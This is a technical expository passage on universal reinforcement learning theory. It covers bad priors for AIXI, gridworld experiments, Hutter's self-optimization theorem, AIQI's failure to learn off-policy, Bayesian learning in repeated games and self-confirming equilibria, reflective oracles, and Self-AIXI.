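If one could identify a "natural" universal machine, its prior might exclude dogmatic cases. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by modelling a process in which machines randomly simulate each other, with probabilities that depend on the length of the compiler needed. He looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights on machines that this process leaves unchanged, but none exists.

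Another idea is to start from a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for two bad priors, the dogmatic prior and the indifference prior. The indifference prior affects agents that care only about their first m steps. Its machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks have the same weight, so the agent's actions don't affect the probability of any sequence of m percepts, and every policy is optimal.

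| Prior | Bits the reference machine needs to simulate the bad machine | Bits the bad machine needs to simulate the reference machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Description of the reference machine and of m, plus a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | Description of the reference machine, of π and of ε, plus a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

For an agent that cares about 1,000 steps, the machine behind the indifference prior needs about 1,000 extra bits to run ordinary programs, so a test for short compilers would reject it. The dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits when ε is 0.1. In the other direction, most of the extra bits describe π, and a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. The test would therefore detect dogmas about complicated policies more easily than dogmas about simple ones. It also depends on a reference machine, so it doesn't remove the need to choose one.

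The constructions at least give two examples of what a natural machine should not be like. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's optimality still depends on the choice of prior, and gives the dogmatic prior as a "notable example" of a bad one.

### Gridworld simulations

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. The standard test is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and can see only which of the neighbouring squares are walls. It loses 1 point for each step it walks. One square contains a hidden dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 and chooses each action by simulating 600 possible futures, each 6 steps long. Most experiments last 200 steps and average over 50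 runs.

In one experiment, Aslanides gave the agent a prior belief that the squares next to its starting corner were very probably traps. In a trap it would lose 5 points per step for ever, whereas waiting in the corner lost it 1 point per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never earned a positive reward. An agent on the dispenser earns an average of 75 points per step.

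This prior is simpler than Leike and Hutter's because the threat applies to particular squares, not to every departure from a policy. For an agent in a corner, it has the same effect as a dogma in favour of staying put. The agent's belief in traps has to be strong only if it expects a lot from a safe square. If it expected a safe neighbouring square to give 75 points per step at once, it would stay put only if it thought the chance of a trap was above 95 per cent. Since the dispenser could be almost anywhere in the maze, the agent expects much less, and a weaker belief is enough to keep it in the corner.

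The experiments in Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) use a uniform prior instead, and compare two kinds of model. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. In the second, it also has to learn the layout, and it treats each square separately. With both models, the agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

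With the first model, it is sensible for the agent to stop once it finds a dispenser, because it knows there is only one. With the second model, it may stop too early. In a 20 × 20 maze with more than one dispenser, the agent explored much of the grid but settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part and did not find a better one near the top. Its prior had not led it to expect a trap, so this is closer to the behaviour in Orseau's theorem than to the effect of a dogmatic prior.

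Other results are harder to interpret. Aslanides reported in his thesis that the agent earned considerably less with the second model than with the first, but the 2017 paper describes its performance with the second model as significantly better. He also found that two agents designed to seek unpredictable percepts and ignore reward earned more than the Bayesian agent, even when the Bayesian agent's planner simulated 2,000 futures per step. He did not explain this result. One possible factor is that every run used the same maze, with the dispenser in an out-of-the-way spot, whereas a Bayesian agent is best only on average over its prior. The dispenser was also the only source of randomness in the maze, so an agent seeking unpredictable percepts would stay there after finding it.

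## Learning from a history that another policy produced

A Bayesian agent that never takes an action may still get evidence about it from another policy's actions. Suppose a policy π′, the historic policy, acts in the true environment μ up to step t, and a Bayesian agent then takes over with the whole record. If π′ tossed a coin every morning to choose between the bridge and the tunnel, an agent that takes over after 20 mornings has about ten trips on each road to learn from, even if it would never have chosen the tunnel itself.

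The agent can learn from a history that another policy produced as if it were its own, because the policy's action probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving the same posterior weights whichever policy chose the actions. The agent then acts well if the history distinguishes between the candidate environments that call for different actions, or if it can find out the rest while giving up little reward. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved a theorem that makes this precise.

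### The theorem and its proof

A policy σ is self-optimizing for a class of environments and a historic policy π′ if, for every environment ν in the class,

V_ν^*(h) − V_ν^σ(h) → 0, ν^π′-almost surely

Here h is the record that π′ has produced in ν, and both values count only the rewards after the takeover. The difference between them is σ's shortfall in ν. Kim and Lee's version of the theorem states that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class and a historic policy π′, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Hutter's version also allows a different σ for each takeover step.

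The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy, written β here, with σ. For every record h,

w(μ | h) · [V_μ^* − V_μ^β] ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V_ν^* − V_ν^β] ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V_ν^* − V_ν^σ]

where the sums run over all candidates and every value is the value after h. The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, so adding the other candidates can only increase the total. The second holds because a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates, and β has the highest such average. The Bayes-optimal policy's average shortfall is therefore no larger than σ's.

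The next step is to show that the right-hand side goes to zero. By assumption, σ's shortfall in ν vanishes on the records that π′ produces in ν, but the actual record comes from μ. Kim and Lee fill this gap in the proof of a related lemma. The records on which σ's shortfall in ν persists have probability zero under ν, and on them the posterior weight of ν almost surely tends to zero. The limits of all the weights add up to 1, so finitely many candidates carry all but a small share of the weight in the long run. The shortfalls in those candidates vanish, and the others add at most their small share because a shortfall is at most 1.

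Finally, the weight of the true environment does not vanish. Its inverse is

1 / w(μ | h) = ξ(h) / (w(μ) · μ(h))

and the expected value of this ratio under μ^π′ never rises from one step to the next. A non-negative process with this property converges to a finite number with probability one, so w(μ | h) has a limit above zero. Such a process also has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. A true environment with a prior weight of 0.05 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.0005. Dividing the inequality by w(μ | h) completes the proof.

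For an agent with a fixed lifespan, Hutter shows that if some policy comes within Δ of the best total reward in every environment of the class, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within Δ / w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. Dividing by the prior weight can make this guarantee weak in practice. With a weight of one in a thousand, the bound is 1,000 times Δ. In pure prediction, the same weight limits total error to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Both are upper bounds, and the agent may do much better than either.

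### Which record the theorem is about

Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because Hutter's 2005 book is unclear about which policy generates the histories. The theorem requires σ to do well on the histories that π′ generates, and its conclusion is also about those histories. Readers may instead assume that σ only has to do well on its own histories, which many exploring policies do.

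In the two-lever problem, let σ pull B once and then stay with the better lever. If a bad B does no lasting harm, σ acts optimally from the second step on in both environments. With σ as the historic policy, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent that inherits a record with one pull of B also chooses the better lever. The theorem does not cover a Bayesian agent that starts with an empty record and never pulls B.

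The same distinction explains why *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can list self-optimization among AIXI's properties and also note that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from learning to act optimally. The self-optimization result is conditional: if any policy is self-optimizing along AIXI's histories, AIXI is too. Orseau proved that AIXI falls short of optimal forever in some computable environment, so no such policy exists. Even a better decision rule that took over from AIXI would fall short in some environment of the class, because AIXI's history leaves out information the rule would need.

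One might try to repair this by exploring until step t and then switching to the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike considers a version in which the agent first chooses actions for the information they yield, which is enough for it to learn the value of every policy. The shortfall after the switch then goes to zero as t grows. But the agent would have to know μ to tell when the shortfall is small enough to switch.

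### Environments that an agent can explore from scratch

An agent's own history is hard to characterise in advance, so Hutter usually proves the condition for all histories at once. He does this for finite-state ergodic Markov decision processes, where "ergodic" means only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one.

His σ does not use the record. When it takes over, it acts at random for Δ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. In an environment with five states and two actions, where every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.5, random actions have at least a (0.5/2)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of reaching any given state within four steps, whatever happened earlier. The error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√Δ.

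The random phase costs at most the share of the discounted reward that falls within it. For a phase of 100 steps, that share depends on the discount function:

| Step at which the random phase starts | Step k counts for 1/k² | Each step counts for 0.99 times the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

Hutter requires the discount function to satisfy γₖ₊₁/γₖ → 1. The value lost over any fixed number of steps then goes to zero, and Δ can grow slowly enough that the value lost over Δ steps does too. The weights 1/k² meet this condition, but geometric discounting does not. σ works after any history, including those the Bayes-optimal policy produces. So if the class is a countable set of ergodic Markov decision processes and the discount function meets the condition, the Bayesian agent comes to act optimally on its own history.

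For an agent with a fixed lifespan of m steps and no discounting, σ explores for about m^(2/3) steps, and its average loss per step shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3). With a lifespan of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1 per cent of its life. Multiplying the loss by 1/w(μ) gives the bound for the Bayesian agent. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01, the factor m^(−1/3)/w(μ) is 1 at a million steps and falls to 0.01 only at a trillion.

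The theorem covers only countable classes, such as all ergodic processes with rational transition probabilities, although Hutter expects most of his results to carry over to continuous families. His examples of ergodic processes include slot-machine problems and classification tasks. He also names some classes that are not Markov decision processes, such as prediction problems and repeated games, but leaves their proofs to other work. Pure prediction is the easiest case. If the agent's guesses don't affect the sequence and it sees every outcome, the record is equally informative whichever policy produced it.

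### The levers with a record of A only

Suppose the historic policy pulls lever A at every step. As before, A always pays 0.5, and the two candidates differ only in whether B always pays 1 or always pays 0.

With a discount factor of 0.9, one harmless trial of a bad B reduces the agent's value by 0.05, from 0.5 to 0.45. This loss is the same after a million pulls of A as after one. A policy that never tries B has a shortfall of 0.5 if B is good. Delaying the trial, or making it only with some probability, reduces one shortfall and increases the other. The best compromise has a shortfall of about 0.045 in both environments, so every policy falls short by at least that much in one of them. No policy is therefore self-optimizing, and the theorem does not apply. Whether the agent ever tries B then depends on its prior.

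Suppose instead that step k has weight 1/k². The loss from a trial at step t is now about 0.5/t, which goes to zero as t grows. The policy "pull B now, then stay with the better lever" is therefore self-optimizing along the record of A, and by the theorem the Bayesian agent must eventually try B, however low its prior for a good B.

We can work out when. Compare a first pull of B at step k with a first pull at step k + 1. If B is good, waiting loses 0.5γₖ. If B is bad, waiting saves 0.5(γₖ − γₖ₊₁), because a later step counts for less. With p the probability that B is good, the agent stops waiting when

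p / (1 − p) ≥ 1 − γₖ₊₁/γₖ

Under geometric discounting, the right-hand side is always 1 − γ, which gives the fixed threshold from the section on the two levers. Under Hutter's condition it goes to zero, so any p above zero eventually exceeds it. For weights of 1/k², the results are:

| Probability that B is good | First pull of B | Cost in value if B is bad | Reward lost by waiting if B is good |
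|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Step 37 | 0.013 | 18 |
| 0.01 | Step 197 | 0.0025 | 98 |
| 0.001 | Step 1,997 | 0.00025 | 998 |

The agent learns nothing while it waits. It tries B because the effective horizon has grown so long that one lost step hardly matters. At step 19, an agent with p = 0.05 would already prefer trying B immediately to never trying it, but it does better by waiting until step 37.

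No horizon is long enough if a bad B is a trap, meaning that pulling it makes both levers give 0 reward forever. Let x be the expected share of the discounted reward that remains when a policy first pulls B, so x is 1 if it pulls B immediately and 0 if it never does. The shortfall is 0.5x if B is bad and 0.5(1 − x) if B is good. These add up to 0.5 under every discount function, so any policy has a shortfall of at least 0.25 in one of the two environments, and the theorem again implies nothing.

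A record of A can still be enough if it contains evidence about B. The lamp beside lever A, for example, lights on 60 per cent of pulls if B is good and on 40 per cent if B is bad. If B is good, 200 pulls of A give on average 40 more lit pulls than unlit ones, and a lead of 40 raises the odds that B is good from 1 to 19 to about 580,000 to 1. A policy that follows the lamp's evidence is self-optimizing under any discount function, even if a bad B is a trap. So the Bayesian agent that takes over is self-optimizing too, although nobody has pulled B.

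When a bad B is a trap, a record that includes a pull of B also meets the condition, but for a less useful reason. The agent inherits the state of the world along with the record, so if π′ has triggered the trap, every policy is equally good from then on.

### An agent that learns action values instead of a model

Kim and Lee prove that the theorem has no counterpart for AIQI, an agent that predicts the return from each action directly, without a model of the environment. In their counterexample, AIQI takes over from a historic policy that tries everything, but still chooses badly.

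In the smallest case, each episode has two steps, and the agent presses left or right at each. Left followed by left gives a reward of 1, left followed by right gives 0, and starting with right gives 0.2 whatever the second press is. The historic policy starts with left half the time, but after a left it presses left again only 10 per cent of the time. The discount factor is 0.5.

Under the historic policy, an episode that starts with left gives an average reward of 0.1, and one that starts with right gives 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so when it takes over, it starts with right except when it explores at random. If it picks a random action 1 per cent of the time, it starts with left in one episode in 200. Its average reward in the next episode is then at most 0.204, while pressing left twice would give 1. AIQI's value is at least 0.199 below the possible 0.333, however long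 the record is. Kim and Lee extend the construction to every prediction horizon of two or more steps and every exploration rate.

AIQI has the information it needs. If it has already pressed left once in an episode, its estimates correctly favour left again, because doing so gave a reward of 1 in its history. But its estimate for the first step averages over what happened next in that history, when the historic policy π′ mostly pressed right. The value of an action depends on both the environment and the policy that chooses the later actions. AIQI learned the value of pressing left and then following π′, but it needed the value of pressing left and then acting as well as possible.

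A Bayesian agent learns the environment factor ν(e | ha), which does not depend on how anyone chooses later actions. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, the class contains only the true environment, so a Bayesian agent has nothing to learn and acts optimally from the start. A larger class would make the comparison fairer and would not change the result much. Suppose the agent knows the shape of the episodes and has to learn the payoffs. The historic policy π′ pressed left twice in 5 per cent of episodes, so the chance that 100 episodes include no example is 0.6 per cent. Once the agent has seen the payoff of 1, it can plan to press left twice, even though π′ rarely did. If π′ had never done so, the agent would have to rely on its prior for that payoff.

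An agent without a model can avoid this fault. Leike describes Q-learning, a common algorithm that also has no model, as off-policy. It values a first press of left by adding the reward to its own highest estimate for the next step, which here is the 1 for a second left, so it would rank left above right on the same record. AIQI instead averages complete returns, and Kim and Lee expected it to fail for that reason.

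Their theorem measures AIQI's loss at the moment it takes over. If AIQI stays in control, new returns come from its own behaviour. Whenever it happens to start with left, it presses left again and gets 1, which moves the average away from its old value. Only one episode in 200 starts this way, so if the old record is long, correcting the average may take a long time.

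## Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

An agent's environment may contain another agent that is learning about it in turn. A standard game for studying this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used here, each player gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
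| Defect | 1 | 0.3 |

The players repeat the game forever, see each other's moves and discount with γ = 0.9. Game theorists call a policy in such a game a strategy. For each player, the other's strategy is the unknown environment, because it determines how the other's next move depends on the history.

Suppose each player is sure that the other is playing grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects then expects to get 1 in that round and at most 0.3 in every later round, which has a value of at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Cooperating has a value of 0.6, so both players cooperate in every round.

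Both are mistaken. Each would in fact have answered a defection by defecting for one round and then cooperating again, whatever the other did during the punishment. A player who defected in every round against such an opponent would get 1 and 0.3 by turns, which has a value of (1 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.9), or 0.668. Whether a defection pays depends on how long the punishment lasts:

| The other's answer to a defection | Highest value after starting with a defection | Better than 0.6? |
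|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| One round of defection | 0.668 | Yes |
| Two rounds of defection | 0.589 | No |
| Defection for ever | 0.37 | No |

A player who believes their opponent plays grim trigger can still plan to forgive an unprovoked defection. An opponent who plays grim trigger never defects first, so under that belief, forgiving is as good a plan for such a defection as any other.

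### How sure a player must be before testing the other

The players need not be certain. Let p be the weight a player gives to the forgiving strategy, with the rest on grim trigger. After a first defection, it is best to keep defecting against either opponent, so the player should defect if

0.668p + 0.37(1 − p) > 0.6

which requires p to be above 0.77. A player who thinks forgiveness as likely as not therefore never defects. Both candidate strategies predict cooperation in every round that the players actually reach, so p is still one half after 10,000 rounds. The player has a grain of truth and makes no prediction errors at all.

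In the problem with two levers and no traps, patience made an agent more willing to try the untried lever. Here it has the opposite effect, because the feared punishment never ends. With γ = 0.99, the threshold for p rises from 0.77 to 0.85. A player with γ = 0.5 would defect in the first round even if it were certain that the other played grim trigger, since defecting is worth 0.65 and cooperating 0.6, and would find out by the third round that the other forgives. The belief in grim trigger works much like a dogmatic prior, but it is far less contrived, since "never forgive" is one of the simplest strategies.

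The mistake happens to benefit the two players as a pair. If one discovered the other's leniency and exploited it, the exploited player's value would fall to 0.142. If both defected in every round, each would get 0.3.

Two players can also remain at the worse outcome because neither knows the other's strategy. Suppose each player defects in the first round and then copies the other's last move, but believes with probability 0.9 that the other always defects and with probability 0.1 that the other copies. The test that gives up the least payoff is to cooperate once, defect in the next round while watching how the other responds, and then choose accordingly. This is worth 0.527 if the other copies and 0.27 if the other always defects, so each player expects 0.296 from it. Defecting throughout is worth 0.3, so neither player ever runs the test. Each gets 0.3 per round forever, although one cooperative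 move by either could have led both to 0.6.

### The theorem of Kalai and Lehrer

Economists usually analyse such games by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The concept does not explain how players would reach an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave an answer based on Bayesian learning.

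They consider any number of players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees all the moves and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The distribution of actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. A grain of truth about the others' strategies is enough for this.
- Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, which means that it maximises expected discounted payoff under them.

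The first conclusion is that every player's predictions of future play become accurate. The second is that, for every ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which play stays within ε of the play of some ε-equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The players need not know one another's payoffs.

The first conclusion follows from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, with the other players treated as the environment. The step from accurate prediction to equilibrium is less obvious, because a player's best reply depends on what the others would do after moves that nobody makes, and the player may be wrong about that.

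The proof for two players replaces each player's real strategy with the one the other player believes they are using. In the cooperative example, this replaces two forgiving strategies with two grim ones. Play stays the same because the beliefs are right about everything that happens. Each grim strategy is a best reply to the other, because it leads to the same cooperation that each player already judged best against a grim opponent. The two grim strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium with the same moves that the real players make. The real strategies do not form an equilibrium, since either player could gain 0.068 by defecting in every round.

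Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion therefore applies to the moves players make, not their full strategies. The margin ε is necessary because beliefs about actual play usually become accurate only gradually, although in the example they are exact from the start.

With three or more players, two of them may hold different beliefs about a third, so there may be no single believed strategy to replace the third player's real one. Repeating the game with moves that everyone can see solves this problem. The players can tell who departed from the usual play, so the substitute strategy can respond to each player's departure as that player expected.

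### Self-confirming equilibrium

If learning corrects only beliefs about what happens, an equilibrium concept for learners should require only those beliefs to be correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposes such a concept. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct along the path of play, the situations that actually arise. Beliefs about other situations may be wrong, since no player ever observes anything that contradicts them. Both examples above are self-confirming equilibria, one with cooperation in every round and one with defection.

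Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) discuss a three-player game, due to Fudenberg and Kreps, in which a self-confirming equilibrium produces an outcome that no Nash equilibrium can. The following story has the same structure, with payoffs chosen for illustration.

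Anna and Ben own a firm that is worth 0.4 to each of them. Anna can dissolve it. If she doesn't, Ben can. If either does, an arbitrator who is not told which of them dissolved it awards everything to one of them, who gets 1 while the other gets 0. Anna believes that the arbitrator would favour Ben, and Ben believes that the arbitrator would favour Anna. So both keep the firm, the arbitrator never decides, and neither of them gets evidence about whom the arbitrator would favour. At least one of their beliefs is false. If the arbitrator would favour Anna, she is giving up 0.6 by keeping the firm.

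The firm does not stay together in any Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, both partners respond to the arbitrator's real strategy. Let q be the probability that the arbitrator chooses Anna. Anna keeps the firm only if q is at most 0.4. Ben keeps it only if 1 − q is at most 0.4, so q must be at least 0.6. No value of q satisfies both conditions.

The example requires that the arbitrator not know who dissolved the firm. An arbitrator who knew could rule against that partner. Anna's and Ben's beliefs would then both be true, and keeping the firm would be a Nash outcome.

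Levine and Fudenberg's conditions for the two concepts to coincide appear in LSE's *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of slides on the paper. In a game where all players move once and simultaneously, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because no situation goes unobserved. In games with several stages, the two concepts give the same outcomes if three conditions hold together:

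- Deviators are observed, so that when play leaves its usual path, the players who move next can tell who caused it. A game with two players always meets this condition.
- Beliefs are unitary, which means that each player has one belief that justifies every strategy the player uses. The alternative is that different strategies rest on different beliefs, as they might in a population where many people take turns in the same role.
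- Beliefs are independent, so that no player expects the unseen choices of two opponents to be correlated.

Anna and Ben's game violates only the first condition. The original paper also claimed that the outcomes coincide under a looser requirement called consistency. A counterexample published in 2010 refuted that claim, but the result for observed deviators still holds.

### Knowing what the others want

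A player who knows the others' payoffs may be able to work out how they would respond to a move nobody has made. Dekel and colleagues build this into a stricter concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium. It requires players to expect an opponent to behave sensibly even off the path of play, as long as that opponent has not already done something surprising.

If Anna and Ben both know that the arbitrator prefers Anna whoever asks, they make the same forecast, and Anna dissolves the firm. They can still disagree if they both know that the arbitrator wants to rule against whoever asked but has to guess who that was. Anna can expect the arbitrator to guess that she asked, and Ben can expect the arbitrator to guess that he did. Each can then reasonably keep the firm, although at most one of them can be right.

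Knowing each other's payoffs would not help the two players either. After one defection, defecting for ever is a best reply for a player who expects the other to do the same, so neither player can rule out grim trigger by examining the other's payoffs.

The knowledge would help in a case that Fudenberg and Levine (2009) describe in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. Two countries compete for a multinational firm's two units of investment. In the equilibrium they study, each country receives one unit and grants the firm a monopoly. A unit of investment is then worth 1 to the country and 2 to the firm. Without monopolies it would be worth 3 to the country and 1 to the firm, raising total welfare per unit from 3 to 4. In one period in ten, the government of one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the firm invests everything in the other country.

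An international agency sets policy for both countries. In the record, welfare was 0 where a country refused a monopoly and averaged 3.3 where it granted one, so the agency continues to require monopolies. If neither country granted them, the firm would still invest in both, and welfare would be 4 in each. The record doesn't show this because it includes refusals by one country at a time but never by both together. An agency that knew the firm's payoffs could work this out without trying it.

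Fudenberg and Levine call such false beliefs superstitions. They report that patient players experiment enough to correct superstitions about play one step off the usual path, but superstitions about play two or more steps away can persist even as the discount factor approaches 1. Their learners play the same game repeatedly and don't try to influence how opponents will treat them later. Experimenting is riskier for the prisoner's dilemma players, since each has only one opponent and a single defection may end that opponent's cooperation for good.

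### Players whose beliefs include each other

Kalai and Lehrer's conclusions all depend on beliefs that are compatible with the truth, in the sense of absolute continuity. A cleverer way of learning would not remove this condition, because their converse of the merging theorem showed that strong merging requires it. A forecaster of coin tosses can meet it by considering many kinds of coin, but two Bayesian players need more, because each must give weight to a strategy that the other works out from its own set of candidate strategies.

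The small class with grim trigger and the forgiving strategy meets this condition because both players are in fact forgiving. Larger classes tend not to meet it. AIXI, for example, is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI agent falls outside its class. Adding that environment would change the class and therefore the best reply, which might again lie outside the class.

The difficulty is easier to see in a simpler game. Two players each show a coin, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they differ. Both care only about the current round. Suppose player 1 correctly predicts that player 2 will show heads with probability above one half. Player 1 then shows heads for certain. If player 2 predicts this, player 2 shows tails for certain, so player 1's prediction was wrong. A probability below one half leads to the same contradiction. Both predictions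 can be right only if each player shows heads with probability exactly one half. But each is then indifferent between heads and tails, and a fixed rule such as "show heads if indifferent" would make the player predictable again.

Game theorists have found simple games, where the players are unsure of the payoffs, in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately. A solution for a large class of games therefore has to specify how players behave when they are indifferent between actions.

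Reflective oracles do this. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above q?" The program may make random choices and query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random.

In the coin game, player 1 asks an oracle whether player 2 will show heads with a probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and shows tails if the answer is yes. The only consistent oracle answers yes to each question half the time, so each player shows heads with probability one half and both predictions are correct.

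A Bayesian player can use the class of everything that a program with access to one such oracle can estimate. If the player breaks ties at random, a program with the same oracle can simulate it, so the class contains the player too. Kim and Lee establish the grain of truth for their agent AIQI this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts that Leike and co-authors (2016) and Wyeth and co-authors (2025) used reflective oracles to widen AIXI's class to environments that contain other AIXI agents. Such agents can give one another positive prior weight, and their predictions of actual play then converge to the truth.

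A player with an oracle can work out exactly how the forgiving strategy and grim trigger would each respond to a defection, but can't learn from the oracle which program the opponent is running. Both strategies are in the class, and rounds of mutual cooperation can't distinguish them, so their relative probability depends on the prior. If these are the only two candidates left, and the prior halves a strategy's weight for each extra bit of program length, the player will risk a defection only if the forgiving strategy is at least two bits shorter than grim trigger. A one-bit difference gives the forgiving strategy probability p = 0.67, below the threshold of 0.77, and a two-bit difference gives p = 0.8.

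## Agents that sometimes act at random

Two forgiving players can cooperate forever without learning that the other forgives, because neither ever defects. A simple way to prevent this is to make an agent sometimes act at random. At each step, the agent takes the action it thinks best with probability 1 − τ, and with probability τ, the exploration rate, it picks an action uniformly at random. If there are |A| actions, each has a probability of at least τ/|A| after every history, so every action is on-policy.

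If γ is 0.9, the two-lever agent that gives lever B a 0.05 probability of being good never chooses to pull it. If the agent's exploration rate is 0.001, it pulls B by accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the first accidental pull shows whether B is good. The table gives the long-run average reward per step.

| What B does | Agent that never tries B | Agent with τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.99975 |
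| Pays 0 and does no lasting harm | 0.5 | 0.49975 |
| Pays 0 and makes both levers pay 0 forever | 0.5 | 0 |

Random trials raise the average long-run reward under the agent's prior from 0.5 to 0.525 if a bad B is harmless, but lower it to 0.05 if a bad B is a trap.

### From the whole future to a single action

On-policy convergence concerns the agent's predictions of its future as a whole. After some history, let D be the total variation distance between those predictions and the true distribution. Kim and Lee prove an inequality that turns a bound on D into a bound on the agent's error about one particular action.

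Let P be the true distribution of the future and Q the agent's prediction of it. Both cover the agent's own next action, because some agents have to predict that too. Now form a hybrid distribution R that draws the next action with its true probability and everything after it from Q. P and R agree about the action, so the distance between them is the average of the errors that follow each action:

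distance(P, R) = Σ π(a) · Dₐ

where Dₐ is the distance between P and Q once the agent has taken action a. R and Q differ only in the probabilities of the next action, so the distance between them is at most D. By the triangle inequality, the average error is at most 2D. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so

Dₐ ≤ 2D / π(a)

An agent that knows its own action probabilities can drop the factor 2, because R and Q are then the same.

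With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.05, so if the on-policy distance is 0.001, the error for either action is at most 0.04. If an action has probability zero, the inequality gives no bound on its error.

The agent still has to try an action to learn its consequences. If B is good, the lever agent is certain to pull B eventually but gives the actual result a probability of only 0.05, so its distance D over the whole future is 0.95 until it first pulls B and zero afterwards.

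The bound gets much weaker for sequences of actions. A policy with τ = 0.1 and two actions may give a particular run of five actions a probability of only 0.05⁵, so the factor 1/π(a) becomes 20⁵, or 3.2 million. With D at 0.001, the bound on the error after those five actions is 6,400, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1. A bound of 0.04 would require D to be about 6 in a billion.

### An agent that predicts itself

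AIXI works out the value of an action by searching all possible futures and choosing the best action at every later step. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching.

Self-AIXI has the usual mixture ξ of environments and a second mixture, ζ, of policies. Bayes' rule raises the weight of each policy that predicted the agent's past actions well. For every action a it could take now, the agent estimates Q_ξ^ζ(h, a), the value in ξ of taking a and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Each step optimises only the current action, but as ζ learns to predict the improved behaviour, later estimates are for a better policy. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero use a similar idea when they train a network to imitate the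 results of a search. In experiments, a runnable approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

The proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI has two steps. The first assumes that the agent's own policy is in the class that ζ averages over. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, with the roles of policies and environments swapped, ζ's predictions then merge with the agent's actual behaviour. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so in the long run no single action has a much higher estimate than the behaviour ζ predicts. The second step must show that if no single change of action helps much, then no other policy is much better.

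### The condition on untried actions

The second step is easy if no single change helps after any history. But Catt and colleagues' first step covers only the histories that the agent produces, so they add a condition. For a policy π, let Δ(h) be the shortfall after history h, V_ξ^*(h) − V_ξ^π(h). They call π sensible off-policy if there is a number α with 1 + α < 1/γ such that, from some step onwards,

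E[ maxₐ Σ ξ(e | ha) · Δ(hae) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ Δ(hae) ]

The sum runs over the next percepts e, and the expectations are over histories that π produces in ξ. The left side is the expected shortfall one step later after the action that makes it largest, and the right side uses the action that π takes. The left side may exceed the right by less than 11 per cent when γ = 0.9, and by about 1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

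The condition stops the shortfall from growing as the proof looks ahead. The shortfall now is at most the gain from the best single change, plus γ times the shortfall one step later after the worst action. If the gain from a single change is below β in expectation, the condition implies

E[Δ now] < β + γ(1 + α) · E[Δ one step later]

Since γ(1 + α) is less than 1, repeating this step gives a total of at most β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9 and 1 + α = 1.05, that is about 18β, which goes to zero as β does.

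Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI, apart from some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion". He gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't sure that it would swim once it was in the water.

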